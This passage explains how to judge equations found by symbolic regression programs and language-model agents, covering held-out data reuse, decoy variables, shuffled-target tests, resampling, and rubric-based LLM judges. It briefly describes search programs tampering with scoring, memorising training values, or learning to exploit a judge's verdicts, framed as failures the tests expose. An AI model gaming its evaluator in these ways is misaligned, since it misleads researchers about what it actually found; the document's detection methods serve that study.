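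Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and each candidate is tested on 1,000 fresh points. For a single candidate, the chance that the true expected loss exceeds the measured average by more than 0.039 is at most 5%. Splitting the 5% equally among ten candidates raises the margin for each only to 0.051. The drawback is that ten candidates need 10,000 measurements.

A sealed test set requires fewer resources. *From Score to Diagnosis* (2026) tests equations on the invented problems of LSR-Synth, using values of time, temperature and similar variables outside the training range. After the search, the researchers evaluate the final equation without refitting its constants or choosing among candidates. They used this procedure to test PostDiag, which diagnoses equations from existing systems and changes their structure. The table shows the share of problems for which predictions were within 1%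 on the sealed data.

| System | Without PostDiag | With PostDiag |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-SR, Qwen3.5-27B | 21.2% | 28.9% |
| SR-Scientist, Qwen3.5-27B | 24.8% | 33.6% |
| SR-Scientist, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 40.6% | 48.3% |
| PySR | 27.1% | 31.0% |

Neither the search nor the diagnosis used the test data, so PostDiag could not have produced these gains by fitting that data. In materials science, accuracy was generally higher outside the training range than within it, so testing outside that range is not always harder.

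A held-out test set gives an independent check only the first time it is used. If the developers see a poor result, change the program and test it again, the test set has become validation data. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) makes the same point about agents that search for forecasting methods, and describes a final holdout as a practical guardrail rather than a complete solution. Public benchmarks have this weakness too, because many research groups develop their systems against the same test sets.

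In practice, reuse may do only modest damage. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) cites several studies in which reused benchmarks showed less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. This is somewhat reassuring about human developers, who make relatively few changes between tests, but less so about a program that can request thousands of scores in an hour.

### Limiting what the search learns

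An evaluator can also reveal less about each result. One such method, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it is a significant improvement on the best so far. If the evaluator ignored improvements below 5σ² in the example of small useless terms, only 0.27% of the terms would pass, and the chance that at least one of the 50 passed would be about 13%. However, a real term with a benefit below 5σ² would usually fail too.

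*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* proposes a stricter method, REUSE, which outputs only whether each candidate is accepted and accounts for every possible sequence of decisions. The number of sequences limits how far a search can adapt to the validation data. With 100 proposals and at most five acceptances, there are about 79 million sequences. If the search receives no other information about the validation data, it is at worst equivalent to choosing from 79 million fixed equations, for which the ceiling is √(2 ln 79,000,000), or 6.0 standard errors. With no limit on acceptances, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences and the ceiling is 11.8 standard errors.

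### Cross-validation and changing subsets

Cross-validation tests on each part of the data in turn. Dabhi and Chaudhary consider it unsuitable for genetic programming because each training run can return a different equation. The average score then describes the search procedure rather than any one equation. A program can avoid this by fixing the structure and refitting only its constants each time, as the pruning method of Guidetti and colleagues does. Every point is then used for testing, which makes the scores less noisy. But a program that compares 10,000 structures by cross-validation still favors those that score well by chance, and one that receives the scores during its search can still adapt to them.

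Soltani and colleagues tested a way to simulate fresh data instead. A flexible model (a random forest) estimates the noise, and the program generates 200 artificial datasets and refits each formula to all of them. The refits provide an estimate of the covariance correction, described earlier, to the training error. In the pools of overfitted formulas, this method ranked the true formula 31.7 on average, far worse than BIC or description length did, and took far more computing time. It may have preferred formulas that were almost equivalent to the true one.

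Some genetic programming systems use random down-sampling, which scores each generation on a new random subset of the training data. According to *A Performance Analysis of Lexicase-Based and Traditional Selection Methods in GP* (2024), a search that uses 10% of the data per generation can run for ten times as many generations with the same amount of computation. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Genetic Programming* (2024) says the purpose is to avoid evaluating any model on the whole dataset in one generation. A formula that scores well by fitting the noise in one subset loses that advantage in the next.

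Over many generations, however, the search uses nearly all the data. With a random 10% subset in each generation, it has used about 65% of the data after ten generations and 99% after 44, so the points left out of any one generation are not a held-out set. Informed down-sampling instead picks the points on which the current formulas behave most differently. *ROIDS* (2026) reports that this improves symbolic regression, though not consistently across problems, and proposes leaving out likely outliers when choosing the points.

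### Better laws than the ones submitted

A search may also find a good equation and then fail to choose it. In one simulated task, GPT-5.5 had to find the law behind a rising level of carbon dioxide. It fitted an exponential curve, which was the form of the hidden law, but submitted a quadratic and scored 0.25 out of 1 for structure.

Huang and colleagues measured how often something similar happened with real data. They reran the fitting code that each model had written for 66 tasks and scored every candidate on the held-out data as if the model had submitted it. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4-mini's best candidate scored 0.14 higher than its submission on average. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was 0.03 to 0.04. Several models had examined about equally good candidates, so much of the difference in their final scores came from which candidate they chose to submit.

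In another experiment, GPT-5.4-mini made 20 independent attempts at each of the 118 real-data tasks. The researchers divided the 20 formulas into four groups of five and asked the same model to pick the best of each group, then the best of the four winners. The model saw the task description, the training data and the programs, but no test scores. Going from 5 attempts to 20 raised the best available scores by 4.5 percentage points for fit and 5.3 for scientific validity. The scores of the formulas the model selected rose by less than 2 points on either measure.

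In 60% of the groups of five, another candidate was at least as good as the selected one on both measures and better on at least one. If the two measures were unrelated and had no ties, a random choice would give 54%, so by this standard the model did no better than chance.

If the agent chose the candidate with the best hidden test score, the test set would become validation data, and no data would remain to measure the chosen formula's true error. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the best-candidate score as a diagnostic that no agent can use. The score also includes some luck. If all 20 formulas for a task were equally good and their test scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the best score would still rise by 4.5 points between 5 attempts and 20. The true gain from perfect selection is thus probably smaller than the reported one.

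A fair remedy has to use data the agent already has. In the proton task, for example, the agent knew the range of the test inputs. It could have fitted its six formulas to the lower values of Q² and compared their predictions for the higher ones, which would have tested extrapolation without using the hidden data. With only 37 points, the comparison would be noisy, and it would stop at Q² = 1.83, well short of 5.85.

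## Tests that show whether an equation exploited the score

A wrong equation can predict held-out data well, so a researcher who wants the law itself needs further tests. Some compare the equation with a known law, so they are mainly useful for judging search programs on synthetic problems. The others work on real data, where the law is unknown.

### Accuracy and exact recovery

SR-Scientist with GPT-OSS-120B made predictions accurate to within 1% on 63.57% of the LSR-Synth problems and to within 0.1% on 49.35%, but it found the correct equation on only 7.00%. On at least 42% of the problems, therefore, its predictions were accurate to within 0.1% even though its equation was wrong.

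The accuracy rule of Xia and colleagues uses the relative error, |ŷ − y|/|y|, which can become very large when y is almost zero. The rule discards the 5% of test points with the largest errors so that a single such point doesn't make a good equation fail.

However, the discarded points may all lie in the same place. In the problems that Xia and colleagues built to train their model, most equations describe a process over time, and the ordinary test points are spread evenly over times from 0 to about 54. A formula could be wrong throughout the first 2.7 units of time and still pass, even if all the important changes in a chemical reaction happened in that period. A narrow false peak or a pole could go undetected in the same way. Reporting the largest error and where it occurs would reveal these failures.

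R² hides much more. The table shows results for three programs that used the language model Qwen3-Coder-480B.

| Program | R² | Within 1% | Within 0.1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaSR | 0.991 | 11.9% | 7.5% | not reported |
| LLM-SR | 0.998 | 41.1% | 18.1% | 5.4% |
| SR-Scientist | 0.998 | 49.1% | 24.6% | 7.0% |

Two programs can also be equally accurate but recover different numbers of exact equations. PySR and uDSR both predicted within 1% on 29.5% of the problems, but PySR found six exact equations and uDSR found one.

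These counts of exact equations depend on a language model too. GPT-OSS-120B compared each equation with the true one ten times, and people decided the cases where its ten answers differed. In a trial on 121 cases, its unanimous answers matched human ones 98.3% of the time. An error rate of 1.7% would mean about two wrong answers across the 129 problems, which is the same size as the gap between LLM-SR and SR-Scientist in the table.

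### When two formulas count as the same

A computer algebra program can often do this comparison instead. *ERBench* computes the difference and the ratio of the two formulas and simplifies both with SymPy. If the difference is a constant, or the ratio is a nonzero constant, the formulas count as equivalent. This definition, which comes from an earlier benchmark called SRBench, is lenient enough that a formula predicting twice the true force everywhere counts as a recovery.

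SymPy can also miss a correct answer. No procedure can decide in every case whether two formulas are equal, so a correct equation in an awkward form may not simplify in time. *ERBench* therefore adds a numerical check, which evaluates both formulas at 1,000 random points with inputs between −100 and 100 and tests whether their difference or ratio is constant. The two checks gave the same recovery rates, and the benchmark now uses only the numerical one because it is far faster.

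Random points can miss a term that matters only in a small region. For example, the wrong answer x differs from the law x + exp(−x² − y² − z²) only by the exponential, which is too small to register unless all three inputs are within about 6 of zero. At most about one in ten sets of 1,000 random points would include such a point.

Exact recovery is also all or nothing, so an equation with one wrong operator scores the same as one that is entirely wrong. *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues, 2024) proposed a finer measure called edit distance, the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one expression tree into the other. If the law is (x + y) × z and the program returns (x + y) + z, the edit distance is 1, because one replacement fixes the operator. The paper divides this distance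 by the number of nodes in the true tree, here five, which gives 0.2. *ERBench* divides it by the number of nodes in both trees together, which gives 0.1. *ERBench* also reports the Jaccard index, the share of distinct subexpressions that the two formulas have in common, which here is four out of six.

Matsubara and colleagues asked 23 volunteers, most of them scientists and engineers, to rate how close various equations were to the true ones. The ratings had a moderate correlation with edit distance (−0.42, where a smaller distance is better) and practically none with R². The way the study computes edit distance has two flaws. It replaces every constant with the same symbol, so sin(2x) and sin(10x) are at distance zero. It also caps the distance at 1, which favours short wrong answers. For a law with ten nodes, returning only one of its variables scores 0.9, while a long formula that predicts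 well can score 1.

### Decoy variables

SRBench (2021) became the standard benchmark in the field. Much of it consists of more than 100 physics equations, and it reports both accuracy and exact recovery. Matsubara and colleagues criticised how those equations had been turned into data. The original data treat even the speed of light as a variable between 1 and 5. About a quarter of the problems duplicate others, since friction (F = μN) and electric force (F = qE) both become a product of two numbers between 1 and 5. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes another complaint, that SRBench's aggregated results obscure important differences between methods. In *Call for Action* (2025), Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues updated SRBench, nearly doubling the number of methods and refining the measures.

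Another problem was that the data contained only the inputs that each law needs. A scientist who studies friction might also record the contact area and the speed, and the search would have to leave them out. Matsubara and colleagues built SRSD, a new set of 120 problems with realistic input ranges, and a second version that adds one to three irrelevant inputs, or decoys, to each problem. An equation that contains a decoy has the wrong structure, which anyone can see without algebra.

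In *MOSAIC-SR*, Zheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran many newer programs on both versions. The table covers the 30 easiest equations. "Accurate" means a test R² above 0.999. The first three rows come from Matsubara and colleagues, who used different computing limits, so small differences between those rows and the others mean little.

| Program | Accurate | Accurate, with decoys | Exact | Exact, with decoys |
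|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSR | 63.3% | 76.7% | 46.7% | 10.0% |
| uDSR | 100% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| PySR | 66.7% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| SBP-GP | 87.3% | 86.7% | 8.0% | 0% |
| SR4MDL | 86.7% | 80.0% | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| MOSAIC-SR | 96.7% | 94.0% | 84.7% | 74.0% |

In the most extreme case, SBP-GP, a genetic programming system, fitted 86.7% of the equations almost perfectly with decoys present but recovered none of them. DSR became more accurate when decoys were added. Of its 23 accurate equations, 11 contained a decoy and only three were exact, so at least nine contained no decoy but were still wrong. By contrast, although nearly two thirds of PySR's equations contained a decoy, none of those had an R² above 0.999.

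An accurate equation can contain a decoy even if the search did not fit noise. Matsubara and colleagues drew each decoy's scale at random, from about 10⁻³³ to 10³³. An input of around 10⁻²⁰ can be added to most formulas without visibly changing their predictions, and an error score does not penalize it.

MOSAIC-SR uses a neural network to suggest structures and then repairs them by local search. It had the highest exact recovery in every group, but recovered only 31.2% of the 50 hardest equations with decoys. Two of its features suit this benchmark. It replaces fitted numbers with known physical constants when they are close enough, and it picks the shortest equation among those with an NMSE below 10⁻¹⁵ on validation data, a level that even the true law would not reach with noisy measurements. Better fit alone does not explain the gain, because on the 12 equations of the older Nguyen benchmark,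 MOSAIC-SR and PySR each fitted 11 almost perfectly, but MOSAIC-SR recovered nine of them exactly and PySR only one.

### A search with nothing to find

When nobody knows the law, a researcher can start by running the same search on data that contain no law. The simplest way is to shuffle the measured values of y among the data points and leave the inputs unchanged, which removes any relation between y and the inputs. The score the search reaches on the shuffled data shows how much it can gain by luck. The constant target on which PySR's default settings failed was a test of this kind on synthetic data.

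In this invented example, a researcher has 60 measurements, and the search returns a formula with four fitted constants and an R² of 0.42. A textbook test, which assumes that someone chose the formula's structure in advance, gives a probability of about one in a million that chance alone would produce a fit this good. The researcher then shuffles y 99 times and repeats the whole search each time, with the same settings and computing time. The best R² is typically about 0.36, and in four of the 99 runs it is 0.42 or higher. Counting the real run, five of 100 did at least this well, so the probability that the whole search would find such a fit by chance is about 5%. Both results can be right, because a search that tries roughly 40,000 independent formulas will find a one-in-a-million fit about 4% of the time.

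If the real R² had been 0.80 and no shuffled run had come near it, the researcher could conclude that y depends on the inputs, but not that the formula is the underlying law. The polynomial that approximates two sines would easily pass this test, because it fits the real data far better than any formula fits shuffled data.

Testing on shuffled data is very good at revealing a broken evaluator. A program that has tampered with the scoring or stores the training values in a table will do as well on shuffled data as on real data. An R² of 0.99 on shuffled training data would be a reason to read the code.

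Shuffling needs more care with measurements made over time. If y drifts slowly, almost any slowly changing input will appear to explain it. Shuffling individual values of y destroys the drift as well as the law, which makes the comparison too easy to pass. Shifting the whole series forward or back by a random interval keeps the drift. A shuffled copy of a real input also makes a good decoy because its scale is realistic. If such copies appear in the returned equations as often as some real input does, there is little evidence that the real input matters.

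Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, had language models experiment in 15 simulated rooms. One law of physics had been altered in 14 of the rooms, and the other room was a control with normal physics. Twelve models explored the control room three times each, and a language model acting as judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports (36.1%). Some of the rejected reports claimed an altered law, and others gave unsupported explanations of ordinary physics. One model inferred that a grey tile had lower friction because a ball rolled further on it, but the ball had already been moving before each push.

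### Refitting on resampled data

A formula that scores better than those found on shuffled data may still contain parts that depend on a few lucky measurements. To find these parts, a researcher can resample the original data with replacement, creating new datasets of the same size in which some points repeat and others are missing. Refitting the constants to many such datasets shows how precisely the data determine each one.

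Any given point is missing from about a third of the resampled datasets. This exposes the hidden pole from the earlier example, which the formula needed only to correct its prediction at x = 0.5. When that point is missing, the remaining data don't constrain the pole's position, and its constants change completely.

Reuter and de Franca describe a faster method that needs only one fit. A constant's 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of its fitted value. If the constant is 0.30 and its standard error is 0.20, the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.70. Because this interval includes zero, the data give no good reason to keep the term the constant multiplies, although they don't prove that the term is absent.

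The same calculation shows which constants are correlated. In a + b·exp(cx) with c close to zero, the exponential is almost a straight line over the range of the data. A line has only a slope and an intercept, but the formula has three constants, so changes in two of them can offset a change in the third. Correlations near 1 or −1 suggest that at least one constant is redundant.

An interval that excludes zero is weaker evidence for a term found by a search than for one chosen in advance. The best of 10,000 useless terms typically gains 7.6 nats by chance, as calculated earlier, which puts its coefficient 3.9 standard errors from zero. The interval doesn't account for the other 9,999 terms. Repeating the entire search on each resampled dataset does, because the search will usually replace a structure it selected by chance with a different one when the data change. But it may select the same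 wrong equation every time if that equation closely matches the law over the whole range.

### Looking beyond the data

Plotting an equation well past the range of the measurements can reveal that it exploited the score. *ERBench* gives the example of a cooling object. A polynomial chosen by BIC fits the first 35 minutes closely and then falls below room temperature. The data don't rule out this drop, but everyday experience does, because objects left in a room don't cool below its temperature.

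The plot should be continuous. On the proton task, where GPT-5.4-mini fitted six kinds of formula, one of the six was

1 − 0.548x/(1 + 14.517x − 6.362x²),

where x stands for Q². The model's code printed predictions at 0, at 1.83 (the end of the training data) and at 5.85 (the end of the test data). For this formula they were 1, 0.840 and 1.02, which looks odd but not absurd. Yet the denominator is zero at x = 2.35. The formula gives −0.72 at x = 2.3 and 2.64 at x = 2.4, and both points lie within the range of the test data. The model submitted a different formula, one without a pole, but the three printed values did not reveal the problem.

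A researcher can find a pole like this without a plot by solving for the zeros of each denominator, or by using interval arithmetic if the formula is more complicated. Some laws do have poles, so the researcher then has to ask whether there is a physical reason for one at that value.

### Scientific validity and who judges it

Researchers can use knowledge of the subject to write a checklist for candidate equations. Huang and colleagues used the published papers to write such a checklist, or rubric, for each task in SciLaws-Bench. Most items concern behaviour, such as whether the output stays positive, rises with a certain input or approaches a known limit. Others concern structure, such as whether a required variable appears. The validity score is the share of items that the equation satisfies.

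Huang and colleagues tested whether better-fitting formulas were also more valid by comparing all 9,279 pairs of submissions to the same task that had different fit scores. The formula with the better fit also had the higher validity score in 53.6% of pairs, counting ties in validity as half, compared with the 50% expected if fit and validity were unrelated. The share rose to 66.4% among pairs whose fit scores differed by at least 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale. The fit scores came from held-out data, so overfitting to the training data does not explain the weak relation.

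Ties make the relation look somewhat weaker than it is. A rubric has only a handful of items, so many formulas get the same validity score, and each tie pulls the figure towards 50%. If half of the pairs were tied, the two scores would agree in 57.2% of the rest, which is still not much better than chance.

The clearest case is Qwen3.7-Max's best-fitting nuclear-physics formula, which describes how gold captures neutrons. The formula includes a resonance that does not exist, a second sharp peak in the capture rate near 47 electronvolts. It met two of the five rubric items, so it would have scored poorly even without the anti-hacking check that reduced its validity to zero. A false peak can improve the fit at other energies because its tails spread over a wide range, but Huang and colleagues do not say whether that happened here.

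To check the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, five experts answered the same questions for 135 submissions, 892 items in total, without seeing its answers. The 92% agreement with their majority, mentioned earlier, corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0.82 with 92% agreement implies about 56% agreement by chance. Pairs of experts had kappas from 0.82 to 0.91, averaging 0.87, so the judge is at the bottom of the human range. The comparison also slightly favors the judge, because the majority view of five experts is usually easier to agree with than a single expert.

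The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was also one of the fourteen contestants, so it could have favoured its own formulas. Its validity score was the second lowest, so there is no obvious sign of this, but a second judge from another company would have been a better safeguard. The judge can also miss rubric violations because it varies one input at a time and holds the others at their median. Suppose a formula contains x₁(1.5 − x₂), where x₂ runs from 0 to 2 with a median of 1. When x₂ is at its median, the formula rises with x₁, as a rubric might require, but when x₂ is above 1.5, the formula falls as x₁ increases.

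A language model that reads the code can also be swayed by the short description in words that begins each submission, where a confident account of a term's physical meaning might affect the verdict. These problems matter little when the judge sees only final answers, but a search that received the verdicts as part of its score could learn to exploit them. Rubrics drawn from published papers also share those papers' limits, and a correct new law might break a rule that everyone had believed.

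### Experiments where the rivals disagree

If several equations survive all these tests, the remaining option is to take a new measurement where their predictions differ by much more than the noise. In one of the altered rooms of Yang and colleagues, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. The balls might have been exchanging colours, or each might have been flipping from one colour to the other. More collisions between red and blue could not have shown which. GPT-6-Astra collided two red balls, which should both turn blue if they flip and stay red if they exchange colours. They stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

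A researcher can calculate in advance where to measure to tell two equations apart. The wrong pendulum formula T = 1 + L differs from the law by at most 6 milliseconds for lengths between 0.8 and 1.2 metres, and each timing has an error of about 20 milliseconds. To make the difference five times as large as the error of the average, a student would need about 270 timings at the best length in that range. Six timings are enough at 1.5 metres, and one is enough at 2 metres, where the formulas differ by 163 milliseconds.

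As with any test on fresh data, the researcher must fix both equations, including their constants, before the measurement. The result applies only to the equations being compared. Even if one predicts the new value and the other doesn't, a third equation that nobody has written down may predict it equally well.
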